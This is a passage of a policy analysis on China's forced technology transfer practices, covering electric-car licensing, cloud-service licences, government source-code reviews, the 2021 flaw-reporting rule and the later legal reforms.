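Tesla's factory also shows how much of the earlier pressure came from the cap on foreign ownership. The 2017 rule was still in force when the plant opened, but a wholly owned subsidiary could meet it with knowledge from its parent, and no Chinese partner had a share in the business. Tesla would still have had to satisfy the reviewers, so the risk of disclosure to an expert panel remained, but it did not have to build up the expertise of a half-Chinese company.

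MIIT then deleted "design and development capability" from the conditions for electric car makers, with effect from 1 September 2020, through its *Decision of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2020). The revised annex, *新能源汽车生产企业准入审查要求* (2020), begins with production capability, whereas the 2017 version began with design. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards and regulation, reported that the purpose was to lower the threshold for entry and stimulate companies.

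The revision weakens the safety argument for the earlier rule. MIIT kept its requirements for tracing important components and inspecting finished cars, and evidently thought it could protect drivers without the separate test of electric car design. But under the general requirements for vehicle makers, *道路机动车辆生产企业准入审查要求* (2019), a passenger car company still needed a dedicated design department, with specialists in areas such as drive systems and electronic controls.

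MIIT also published a revision of those general requirements in January 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gasgoo's *MIIT Revises and Releases "Road Motor Vehicle Production Enterprise Access Review Requirements"*, its safety rules require makers of electric cars to keep a file on every vehicle they sell, trace its battery and monitor its condition until its owner retires it. Their monitoring systems must also connect to local and national government platforms. This gives the authorities information about how cars perform on the road, which is different from the drawings and control software that foreign companies had worried about.

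### How much the rules helped China's car makers

China now has some of the world's most successful electric car makers, but the sequence of events casts doubt on a simple account that credits the access rules. For older industries, the New York Times report on the Volt did credit forced transfers with helping China build large wind turbine, high-speed train and water purification businesses.

BYD, which became the largest Chinese maker, started as a battery company and was already selling the e6 while GM was arguing about the Volt. Japanese and European companies were keeping their newest technology out of China for fear of losing it. To that extent, the policy reduced the foreign technology available to learn from. It may have worked better on companies such as Ford that had other reasons to produce in China.

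The licensing rules and subsidies could also have strengthened China's car industry without any technology transfer from abroad. The rules applied to Chinese makers too, so a company that wanted a licence had to build its own design team and buy its own test equipment. Subsidies worth up to $19,300 a car gave Chinese makers a protected market where they could sell and improve early models.

Joint ventures still trained engineers and bought parts from Chinese suppliers, and some of that experience must have reached other companies. The same is true of Tesla's factory, which has no Chinese part-owner. Chinese electric car sales grew fastest after 2020, when the ownership cap and the special design test were both gone. Earlier transfers could have prepared companies for that growth, but the timing alone does not show how much they contributed compared with subsidies, domestic research and a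 very large home market. Economists have tried to measure the effect of joint ventures more directly.

### Cloud services that foreigners could not run

A cloud provider rents out computing power and software from its data centres. In China it needs a value-added telecommunications licence that covers data-centre services. American companies could not obtain one. China did not promise to open this service to foreign investors when it joined the WTO, and in practice it let only investors from Hong Kong and Macao own part of a licensed company.

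Unlike the electric car rules, the cloud licence did not require anyone to master a foreign technology. A foreign provider entered the market by contracting with a licensed Chinese company, which operated the service using the provider's technology and usually its brand. Microsoft, for example, licensed its Azure technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, which ran the service from data centres in China and signed the contracts with customers. This service was separate from the one Microsoft operated in the rest of the world.

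Under such a contract, Microsoft could keep the source code and give 21Vianet only the finished programs and the instructions for running them. But an operator still has to know how to install the software, respond to failures and handle sudden increases in demand. Some of this is valuable know-how that a provider would not normally teach another company. It is well documented that Microsoft had to involve a licensed operator, but less well documented how much 21Vianet learned, which would depend on terms that the companies did not publish.

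In November 2016 MIIT circulated draft rules that would have restricted these contracts. They would have required a Chinese licence holder to report its cooperation with a foreign partner to the authorities, and barred it from lending the partner its licence, even indirectly. They would also have barred the partner from signing contracts directly with customers, and the licence holder from offering the service solely under the partner's brand.

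The restrictions had an ordinary regulatory purpose. A licence means very little if an unlicensed company can run a service behind the licence holder's name, and an authority that wants one company to answer for a data centre has reason to insist that this company controls it. But the restrictions also pushed more of the foreign providers' business towards their partners. The providers could still supply technology, but would have had less contact with the customers who used it and less control over brands they had built elsewhere. Losing customers is not in itself forced technology transfer, though it makes it easier for the partner to replace the foreign technology later, because the customers already deal with the partner.

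### Amazon's sale to Sinnet

Beijing Sinnet Technology had operated Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in China since August 2016. In November 2017 Sinnet announced that it would buy the AWS cloud assets in China for up to 2 billion yuan ($301.2 million), according to Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017).

AWS sold Sinnet "certain physical infrastructure assets" and still owned the intellectual property for its services worldwide, according to NDTV. Some early reports had said that Amazon was selling its entire Chinese cloud business, but AWS told reporters that it "did not sell its business in China" (techpartner.news, *Amazon Web Services sells China assets to local partner*, 2017). Sinnet said the purchase would help the service comply with local rules and improve its quality and security.

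In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Amazon to Sell Part of Its Cloud Business in China*, AWS said it had sold the equipment because Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or running some of the technology behind cloud services. This is stronger evidence of compulsion than most of the complaints USTR collected, because a named company made the statement publicly while still doing business in China. It is less clear which rule required the sale at that time, since MIIT's 2016 text was still a draft and Amazon had already handed operation of the service to Sinnet.

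Owning equipment is also different from knowing how to design it. Anyone can buy a standard server, and owning one reveals little about the cloud service that runs on it. If the sale included machines that Amazon had designed for its own use, Sinnet could have learned more by opening and studying them, unless the contract prevented it. Whoever controls a server may also be able to copy its programs, but these are normally in a form that a person can't easily read, and a provider can add technical protections. Owning the hardware would therefore not give Sinnet the AWS source code.

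Ownership restrictions made Amazon sell equipment it would presumably have preferred to keep. The sale also put its partner, Sinnet, in a better position to learn how the service worked. None of the accounts of the sale reports that Sinnet copied Amazon's technology or passed it to a larger Chinese cloud company. Amazon's statement about its intellectual property suggests it thought it could prevent this, though it would also have wanted to reassure its shareholders and customers.

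### The pilot opening since 2024

In April 2024 MIIT announced a pilot programme that lets foreign investors wholly own companies providing data-centre and certain other telecommunications services. The pilots are in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. Xinhua's *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026) reported that the ministry had approved 166 foreign-invested companies between February 2025, when it gave the first approvals, and June 2026.

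The total covers data centres, internet access and information services, and Xinhua did not say how many companies had permission to run data centres. A company that offers a narrow online service to its industrial customers counts the same as a cloud provider. The figure is evidence that foreign companies can now get these approvals, but not that American cloud companies have taken back their services from their Chinese partners.

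Accounts also differ on how much of China the opening covers. People's Daily Online (2026) stated in *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* that the approved companies could serve customers throughout China. Jiang (2026) stressed in *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs* that the relaxation was still limited to the pilot zones. Both can be right if a company must be established in a zone but may sell its services elsewhere.

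Full ownership removes the main source of pressure in the Microsoft and Amazon arrangements, because a company that qualifies no longer has to teach a Chinese operator to run its service. It can operate its own machines, sign its own contracts and decide which employees learn how the system works. Authorities can still demand information when they license the company or review its security.

The opening has come late for foreign providers. Yang Guang, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, told Jiang that competition in these services was already fierce and that he expected no significant effect on the domestic market. Foreign car makers had a somewhat better chance in 2018, when Tesla could still enter a young market with a product many Chinese buyers wanted. A foreign cloud provider that arrives now has to win customers from established Chinese companies, and some of them may have already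 used the provider's technology for years through a contract with its partner.

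## Source code and software flaws in Chinese security reviews

Even a wholly foreign-owned company may have to submit its products to a Chinese security review, and the reviewers may ask for source code. China has written such requests into several rules since 2008, and in 2021 it began requiring companies to report newly found flaws in their products.

A company that complies risks having a competitor copy its product or an intelligence service learn how to break into the computers that run it. To copy the product, a competitor would need most of the program, or at least the design of its most valuable parts, along with engineers who could rebuild and maintain it. An attacker may need only a few lines of code. For example, if a program copies incoming data into memory without checking its length, someone who sends too much data may be able to take control of the computer. A reader can remember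 a mistake like that and describe it later, even if the rules forbid taking notes.

Copying source code mainly costs the developer sales, while an attack that exploits flaws in the code hurts the developer's customers, who may include foreign governments. A promise not to give the code to competitors therefore does not protect those customers if the reviewer works for an intelligence service.

### Certification of security products

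From 1997, companies needed approval from the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, to market hardware or software designed to protect information systems. This review largely concerned the products' technical functions, according to *3 Ways Cybersecurity Law in China Is About to Change* (2016), a briefing by the law firm Covington. An examiner can test many of these functions without seeing the source code, for example by checking which traffic a firewall blocks.

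By 2008 China had announced a compulsory certification scheme for 13 types of product, including firewalls, secure routers, database systems, anti-spam software and chip operating systems (*China Demands Computer Encryption Codes From Cyber Security Firms*, 2010). Certification required factory visits and tests in government-approved laboratories, and could take 100 days or more, according to Pinsent Masons' *China drops controversial 'trade barrier' for IT products*. McDonald reported in *US, Europe press China to drop tech security rule* (2010) that suppliers would also have to disclose encryption codes and other trade secrets to a government panel. Trade groups said that such panels included employees of rival Chinese companies.

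"Encryption codes" could mean either the method a product uses to encrypt data or the keys. Good encryption stays secure even when everyone knows the method, as long as the key stays secret. A company that showed the panel its method would mainly risk a competitor copying the design or an attacker finding a mistake in it. Anyone who obtained the keys could read the data directly. William Soileau, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Pinsent Masons that it was unclear what suppliers would have to disclose or how the testers would protect trade secrets.

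Suppliers that disclosed such information could also lose business in other countries. Industry researchers told McDonald that some countries barred suppliers from selling security products to banks and other customers if they had revealed sensitive details, such as encryption coding, to Chinese regulators. Those governments were evidently worried about attacks rather than copying, since a Chinese copy of a firewall would not harm their banks.

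China had planned to apply the scheme to all sales from May 2009. After American and European complaints, it postponed the start by a year and limited the scheme to government purchases. Stephanie Wong, a lawyer in Hong Kong, thought the change brought the scheme closer to common international practice, since other governments also test security products for some of their own systems. The European Union still objected, and its trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, said in April 2010 that he could not see the security case for the scheme.

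Beijing said the disclosure rules were meant both to protect national security and to develop Chinese industry. In 2008 the president of a state-sanctioned business group told state media that the rules would shield Chinese suppliers from foreign rivals, which held 70 percent of the market. Foreign companies therefore had reason to fear that their designs would reach competitors. However, an official of a foreign trade group suggested to McDonald that the aim was to drive foreign suppliers out, because Beijing knew they could not reveal key details. If so, the policy could succeed even if no technology was transferred.

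China kept certification for government purchases. Milton's *How do China's Information Security Laws Affect You?* describes a certification mark that information security products needed before state agencies could use them, and that was voluntary for most others. A supplier that did not want to disclose its designs could therefore avoid selling to the government, but it would lose a very large market.

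### The bank rules of 2014

The next major demand came after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013. He disclosed that American spy agencies had planted code in technology exports to spy on targets overseas, according to iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*. A Chinese regulator therefore had a specific reason to worry about the code in American software that Chinese banks used.

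The China Banking Regulatory Commission issued a general policy in September 2014 and detailed guidelines that December, telling banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) identifies the two documents as Circulars 39 and 317. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons reported that the guidelines divided products into 10 categories and more than 60 subcategories, each with its own conditions. Suppliers of certain products had to file source code with the commission. Other conditions included having a research and service centre in China, and intellectual property owned or controlled by Chinese citizens or institutions.

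The rules put pressure on foreign suppliers through the banks that bought from them. Each bank had to increase its share of secure and controllable products by at least 15 percent a year, to at least 75 percent by 2019. A foreign supplier that refused to file its code could still offer its software to other industries, but the share of products that banks could buy from such suppliers would have shrunk each year.

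Filing source code with a regulator is riskier than showing it to one. A regulator that holds a copy can search it for as long as it likes, give it to outside specialists and return to it years later to look for flaws that new kinds of attack could exploit. A complete copy would also be much more useful to a competitor than an official's memory of the code. When Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) described the commission's guidelines in March, the commission had not published them, so the public did not know how it planned to protect the code.

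Checking code for backdoors is a reasonable response to what Snowden disclosed. The condition on intellectual property is harder to justify on security grounds, since a Chinese-owned program can contain the same mistakes. Chinese ownership might make it harder for an American agency to pressure the developer, but it would also steer the banks' spending towards domestic companies.

The authorities suspended the guidelines within four months. On 16 April 2015 Zhao Zeliang, an official at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told several foreign trade associations about the decision. One of them, USITO, reported in *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* that Zhao said parts of the guidelines were out of line with China's national principles and needed revision, but that the government would still require the banking commission to improve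 security. None of these accounts names a supplier that had filed its code before the suspension.

At the 2015 summit between Presidents Obama and Xi and two bilateral meetings in 2016, China also made commitments to the United States about "secure and controllable" rules for the commercial sector, according to the USC US-China Institute. The bank rules are good evidence that a Chinese regulator wanted copies of source code. They also show that foreign governments and companies could get such a demand withdrawn when it was in writing and applied to a whole industry.

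### Testing under the Cybersecurity Law

In 2017 the Cybersecurity Law made it a general requirement for companies to have "critical network equipment" and security products certified or tested before sale. This had to be done by an institution approved by the industry ministry, the police ministry, the internet regulator and the national certification administration. The first catalogue covered routers with a capacity of at least 12 terabits per second, according to Inside Privacy's *Chinese authorities release catalog of network and cybersecurity products*. Routers of that capacity serve very large networks, so the threshold excluded those that most homes and offices use.

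The catalogue made it clearer which products needed testing, but companies also needed to know what the testers would ask to see. A laboratory can measure a router's capacity without reading its software. To rule out a backdoor, however, it may ask for the source code, as American companies had feared.

An older scheme, which grades Chinese information systems from one to five by their sensitivity, did mention source code. According to the trade research centre ECIPE, companies making systems at level three or above had to disclose source code, encryption keys and other confidential information. But ECIPE reported that such systems could contain only products developed by Chinese companies. If so, foreign suppliers would have been excluded before they had to disclose any code, and the disclosure rule would have applied mainly to domestic companies.

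Later review measures focused more on the purchase than on the product. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took effect in June 2020 and which China revised in 2022, an operator of critical infrastructure applies for a review if something it plans to buy could affect national security. The operator submits the contract, its own risk analysis and any other material the reviewers need, which could include technical secrets that only the supplier has. In May 2023 the internet regulator announced that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review, and told these operators to stop buying its products. It did not publish the technical findings, so outsiders could not tell what the reviewers had examined or whether the problem was real.

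### How Microsoft, IBM and Apple responded

Microsoft agreed to show its code to the Chinese government in February 2003, long before any of these rules. It signed the agreement with the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), which represented the government. Microsoft (2003) described this as part of a worldwide programme that gave national governments controlled access to Windows source code. Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, briefed President Jiang Zemin on it the same day.

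That September CNITSEC opened a laboratory in Beijing for reading the code. Seven other Chinese organisations also received controlled access, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003). These organisations, which could read parts of the code, included two government research institutes, the software company China Software Corp., and the security companies Beijing Topsec and Venus Info Tech.

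In September 2016 Microsoft announced a "transparency center" in Beijing, where government specialists could test its products. Scott Charney, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the programme, said visitors could review products by hand and with software tools but could not alter what Microsoft delivered (Vanian, 2016, *Here's One Way Microsoft Is Trying To Improve Relations in China*). A month later Microsoft opened a similar centre in Brazil for governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. Many governments outside China were worried about American surveillance too, and Microsoft wanted to keep them as customers.

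IBM's arrangement became public in October 2015. *IBM allows Chinese Government to review source code* (Krishna Kumar, 2015) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials from the industry ministry, MIIT, could view the code of some IBM products in a secure room. The newspaper cited two people briefed on the practice, but did not know which products were involved or how long the officials could spend on them. IBM then confirmed, without naming China, that it let certain countries review portions of its code.

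IBM also pointed out that other companies ran similar programmes. Reuters' *IBM Says Some Governments Allowed to Review Its Source Code* (2015) noted that Microsoft had agreements with Russia and the United Kingdom as well as China. The same week, IBM announced it would offer its cloud platform in China through 21Vianet, which already ran Microsoft's Azure service there. IBM had good commercial reasons to keep the government's trust, but neither IBM nor Microsoft said a Chinese licence had depended on showing its code.

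Apple refused a similar request. Its general counsel, Bruce Sewell, told a congressional subcommittee in April 2016, "We have been asked by the Chinese government," and added, "We refused" (Fortune, 2016). Reuters' *Apple refused to hand over source code to China* reported that the request had come within the previous two years. Sewell was answering American law enforcement officials who had criticised Apple's position on encryption, so he had a reason to show that the company treated all governments alike. However, Nextgov's *Apple Official Says Company Doesn't Give China Access to its Source Code* (2016) noted that he was under oath, so a false answer would have been a serious risk for him and the company.

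Sewell's testimony is among the clearest evidence of a Chinese demand for source code, because a named senior executive confirmed it publicly. The reports do not say which agency asked, what rule it relied on or whether it threatened any consequences. Apple went on selling phones in China, so at least one large company could refuse. A supplier of software to banks or government offices might have found it harder, because a regulator can influence what those customers buy much more easily than what millions of individual phone buyers choose.

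### What a supervised reader can learn

In a supervised viewing, the company keeps the code on its own equipment and controls who reads it. IBM said its demonstrations took place in secure rooms with "no external communications links", according to Fortune (2015). A person familiar with the company's policy told iTnews (*IBM letting governments review its source code*) that reviewers had to use an IBM security application and could not take code out of the room. IBM also said its procedures prevented anyone from copying or altering the code. Microsoft's centre in Brazil had reinforced walls and strict security settings, according to Reuters' *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy 'Back Doors'* (2016).

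Microsoft also lets approved officials read code online. According to Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code*, they sign in to a secure website with individual accounts and can search and browse the code of products such as Windows, Office and SharePoint, but not change it. Individual accounts let a company log who opened which file and when. If an attack later exploits a flaw in a file that only a few people had read, investigators can start with those people. But the log can't show what a reader noticed, and someone reading outside the company's premises could photograph the screen.

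These precautions work fairly well against copying. Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour would need about 25 working years to finish a 50-million-line program, and could not rebuild it from memory. A skilled reader could still learn how the developer had solved a difficult problem, such as dividing work efficiently among many processors. That would save a competitor some research, but its engineers would still have to write and test their own version.

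The precautions are much weaker against an attacker. Analysis tools and searches can lead a reader to the code that handles passwords or incoming data, where mistakes are especially dangerous. The programmers' comments and the names they chose explain what each part is supposed to do. A reader who finds a flaw needs to remember only where it is and what triggers it, and can then test it outside the room on an ordinary copy of the product.

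Attackers can also find flaws without the source code, though having it makes the work faster. They can buy the program, translate it back into a rough but readable form, and feed it faulty data until it crashes. So when Chinese hackers exploit a flaw in Windows, outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone found it during a supervised viewing of the source code.

Viewing source code also gives the government only limited reassurance. An official who finds nothing suspicious still has to check that the code on the screen is the code in the product. The most convincing check is to build the program from the source and compare the result with the version on sale. If the company does not allow this, the official has to take its word that the two match, which the review was supposed to establish. The regulator may then have a legitimate reason to ask for more access, which increases the risk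 to the company.

### The evaluation bodies and the security ministry

The risk of a supervised viewing depends heavily on who sends the readers. The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, carries out most of the country's cyberespionage abroad, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Researchers have linked CNITSEC, which signed the 2003 agreement with Microsoft, to this ministry.

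*Sleight of hand*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), identifies CNITSEC's Beijing counterpart as the regional office of the ministry's 13th Bureau. It also cites Nigel Inkster, a former British intelligence official, who attributed the national centre itself to the ministry. Experts told the congressional commission that the bureau had spent 20 years getting early access to software flaws, which would mean it started at about the time of the Windows agreement.

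Other bodies besides CNITSEC had such connections. Cary and Del Rosso describe Topsec, one of the companies with access to Windows code in 2003, as a Chinese military contractor connected to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. The China Software Testing Center, which belongs to MIIT, listed on its website the Ministry of State Security as a customer and held a certificate from the 13th Bureau.

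These links make the concern about security exploitation much better founded than the fear that a panel member might work for a competitor. An organisation with ties to an intelligence service had permission to read the code of a program used by governments around the world. None of these sources traces an attack to a flaw found in the Beijing laboratory, or a Chinese product to code read there. Microsoft opened its new Beijing centre 13 years after the first laboratory, which suggests it considered the risk manageable, although it also had a large market to protect.

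The connection does not prove bad faith in every review. Intelligence agencies in other countries also advise on civilian security, and Britain has inspected equipment from the Chinese company Huawei under the supervision of its own intelligence services. An agency that knows how attackers work can be very good at finding flaws. But it can either report a flaw so that the foreign supplier can repair it or keep the flaw secret for later use, and the supplier may never find out which it did.

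### Reporting flaws within two days

China's 2021 rule on software flaws gives the government some of the most useful information a code review could produce, without anyone reading the code. The internet regulator, the police ministry and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued it that July, and it took effect in September. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days of discovering them. MIIT then shares the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks.

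The rule also limits what researchers can publish. They generally cannot describe a flaw before the developer has patched it, unless they coordinate with the developer and MIIT. They also cannot publish working code that shows how to exploit it. These limits can protect users, since criminals could exploit a flaw that is published too early. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* listed the publication limits and the duty to report to the authorities among the most controversial parts of the rule.

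An unpatched flaw is useful to an attacker because the victim has no patch to install and security software may not recognise the attack. It becomes less useful once the developer releases a patch, although customers who are slow to install the patch remain exposed. An intelligence service therefore needs a steady supply of new flaws. Cary and Del Rosso cite the security company Mandiant, which found that developers took an average of nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, a company that met the two-day deadline would give the Chinese authorities about a week to use the flaw before a patch was available.

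A flaw report is of very little use to a competitor who wants to copy the product, because it describes a mistake rather than how the program works. The 2021 rule is therefore a poor example of forced technology transfer in the commercial sense. The main danger is to the people and organisations that use the software.

China has enforced the duty at least once. In late 2021 a researcher at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a vast number of other products, and privately told the foundation that maintains it, as good security practice recommends. According to the Atlantic Council, MIIT then suspended Alibaba's cloud subsidiary from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

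The two-day reporting duty is still in force, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* warned that the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies could face Chinese fines for not reporting a flaw in time, and penalties under American export rules for reporting it without meeting those rules' conditions.

### Evidence that reported flaws reach attackers

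Cary and Del Rosso examined the public websites, membership lists and rulebooks of China's flaw databases to find out who could receive the reports. CNCERT/CC runs one database, and the organisations with access to it include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau, Topsec and a university centre that researches methods of sustained cyberattack. A report that a foreign company files with MIIT can therefore reach an intelligence service through official channels.

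The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate database, which draws on 151 Chinese cybersecurity companies. The study calculated that these companies employed at least 1,190 researchers and supplied at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 were critical. These figures are based on the minimum requirements for membership, such as 35 flaws a year from a top-tier company, not on a count of actual reports. They also cover companies that chose to become suppliers, so they do not measure how many flaws the ministry gets from the 2021 rule.

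The best evidence of misuse also concerns this database and predates the rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database had published some of the most serious flaws unusually late, and concluded that the ministry had probably passed these to its hackers first. The database's monthly reports stop in November 2017, the month Recorded Future published its findings, and Cary and Del Rosso say that the ministry wiped the historical data from its website. This makes it less convincing that the administrators were only holding back dangerous flaws until users had a fix, although the case still rests on a statistical pattern.

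Evidence on the 2021 rule is more circumstantial. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and said the rule was a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data was not enough to show a trend. The hackers could also have found more flaws themselves, or bought them.

The study found a more specific warning sign in flaws affecting industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred of these flaws a year in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT had passed the reports to the manufacturers, they would have released patches and CNCERT/CC would then have published the flaws. The two researchers suspected that manufacturers were not receiving the reports. At least one foreign company told them it reported flaws in its own products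 to MIIT but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. Security researchers may also have become more reluctant to report flaws, so the drop in publications does not show that an intelligence service used the missing ones.

Only Chinese citizens with a Chinese telephone number could access MIIT's database, and the study could not determine which users could read which reports. If Chinese security companies can read all of them, they can program their products to detect attacks before a patch exists, which would benefit their customers. The study also did not trace any individual flaw from a foreign company's report to an attack.

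American intelligence agencies also collect software flaws, as Chinese officials could fairly point out. The National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years before criminals used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and companies in many countries. But the United States does not require every software company to report new flaws to the government before the company has fixed them.

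### Microsoft's early warnings

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells some security companies about flaws early so that they can update their products before attackers learn of them. The members included at least a dozen Chinese companies, which received the information at least 24 hours before the public, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). No Chinese regulator had asked Microsoft to share this information, but the 2021 rule could oblige a Chinese member to report what it learned.

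In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme that gives security companies early warning of flaws had leaked the details. That month it also restricted access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These members now receive a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the attack (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

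Microsoft did not publicly establish that there had been a leak, or that a Chinese member had caused one. Cuddy declined to discuss the investigation's findings and said only that several explanations were possible, according to Claims Journal. China's embassy in Washington said it did not know the details and called cybersecurity a "common challenge" for all countries.

The timing does not settle the question either. A member that received only 24 hours' notice could wait until Microsoft had released the patch and still report the flaw within China's two-day deadline. A member with longer notice would have had to tell MIIT while customers were still unprotected. Someone at a member company could also have sold or shared the information without the government's involvement.

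Microsoft had already dealt with one proven breach in 2012, when it expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from the programme for violating its non-disclosure agreement after confidential information from the programme became public. That breach did not involve a regulator. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), published by FDD, an American think tank critical of Beijing, also noted that the 2025 episode was not the first. Its title overstates what Microsoft did, since the Chinese members still receive written warnings. Written warnings are less useful to an attacker than working code, but without the code it is harder for the companies to test whether their products can block the attack.

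## China's 2019 ban on forced transfer and the complaints since

When China's flaw-reporting rule took effect in 2021, Chinese law already banned officials from forcing foreign companies to transfer technology. The legislature had adopted the ban in March 2019, eight months after the State Council, China's cabinet, said that China had "never had a policy" of forcing such transfers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, quotes that statement as a misleading promise in *Comments to USTR for Its Section 301 Investigation*. The ban is not necessarily an admission that such a policy existed, since a government can forbid something that individual officials do against its wishes. But later complaints can be judged against a specific rule.

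### What the new laws forbid

The *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 22 leaves the terms of technical cooperation to the companies involved and prohibits officials from forcing a transfer by administrative means. Liang writes in *Foreign intellectual property protection in China* that lawmakers wrote it in response to foreign investors' complaints. Article 23 requires officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn in their work and prohibits them from illegally passing those secrets on.

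Article 22 alone might not cover an official's request for too much detail in a safety file, because the official has not ordered anyone to transfer technology. Article 24 of the *Implementing Regulations of the Foreign Investment Law* (2020) goes further by prohibiting forced transfer through licensing, inspections or penalties, even in disguised form. Article 25 allows authorities to request only the trade secrets their duties require, and they must keep those secrets from staff who are not involved.

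In April 2019 the legislature also amended the Administrative Licensing Law, which covers both Chinese and foreign applicants. Article 31 already barred requests for unrelated material. It now also bars officials from making technology transfer a condition of a licence, or requesting it directly or indirectly during the review. Article 5 extends the duty of confidentiality to outside experts who take part. It makes exceptions for national security and major public interests, though applicants may object before an authority releases their information. The amendment thus kept a public interest exception, something the US-China Business Council had warned about in 2014.

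China also changed its rules on technology imports in March 2019. Under the old rules, a foreign company that licensed technology to a Chinese one had to cover the Chinese company's liability if a third party sued over its use. Improvements belonged to whichever company made them, and the contract could not give them to the foreign company instead. China dropped both provisions. They were among the rules the United States had challenged at the WTO, and that case was then suspended, according to the Cato Institute (2020). A broader European case was still open at the time.

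China deleted the published licensing rules that had drawn the complaint. This is the clearest improvement because anyone can check it. It made licensing contracts fairer but did not affect what a reviewer could ask an applicant to disclose.

### The Phase One terms on regulators

The United States and China signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. Its official title is the *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020), and it has detailed terms on the information that companies give to regulators. Article 1.9 commits China to prohibit officials and outside experts from disclosing this information without authorisation. China must also require authorities at all levels to:

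- request no more than they need for a legitimate investigation or regulatory task;
- give access only to government staff who need it for that work;
- keep the information secure;
- keep it from outside experts or advisers who compete with the company, or who have an actual or likely financial interest in the result;
- give companies a way to seek an exemption from disclosure and to challenge disclosures to third parties;
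- punish unauthorised disclosure with penalties that deter it, including fines, suspension or dismissal and, once China has amended the relevant laws, imprisonment.

Under Article 2.3, neither country may pressure the other's companies, "formally or informally", to transfer technology to its own companies in return for a licence, market access or any other advantage. Neither may make foreign companies disclose more sensitive technical information than they need to show that they comply with the rules. Both must keep what they receive confidential. USTR says in its *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet* that China's obligations cover unwritten practices and local governments, where problems had often arisen.

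Under the rule on experts, the company that found a rival's vice president on its environmental panel could have named his employer and asked the authority to keep the company's documents from him. The company that had to state exact temperatures and pressures would have a harder case, because it would need to show that ranges were enough. The agreement does not define what is necessary or appoint anyone independent to decide.

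Article 1.9 also omits one of the council's main requests, a deadline for destroying sensitive files after the review. It protects companies better against competitors than against intelligence services, because it limits access to officials with a legitimate regulatory function, and a security ministry that advises on product reviews could claim to have one.

If a secret does leak, Article 1.5 makes it easier to sue the company that uses it. Once the owner produces evidence that the company had an opportunity to obtain the secret and uses materially the same information, the company has to show that it did not misappropriate the secret. This could help a lot when the leak came through a review, because the owner would not have to prove exactly how the file reached the competitor. The owner would still need to connect the competitor to the file, though, and the agency holds the records of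 who read it.

American negotiators did not get everything they wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some experts thought China had deferred most issues about its industrial policies, including technology transfer requirements, to future talks.

### USTR's 2024 review

In May 2024 USTR published its *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation*, which assessed whether the 2018 tariffs had worked. USTR credited the tariffs with encouraging China to amend its laws and reducing American companies' exposure to forced transfer. But it called China's measures "superficial" and found that many of the old practices continued, including pressure through joint ventures, licensing and opaque administrative reviews.

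A superficial change can still reduce exposure, for example if officials become more careful about what they demand. USTR also had an interest in both conclusions, because it would be hard to justify keeping the tariffs if they had achieved nothing, and there would be no reason to keep them if they had solved the problem.

The most specific evidence in the review's executive summary concerns theft. USTR counted at least 31 people and companies that the US Justice Department had indicted since January 2018 for obtaining intellectual property with the Chinese government's direction or support. It also cited the security company CrowdStrike, which attributed 67 percent of state-sponsored cyber intrusions between mid-2020 and mid-2021 to China. An indictment is easier to check than an anonymous complaint, but neither figure shows what Chinese reviewers did with the documents companies gave them.

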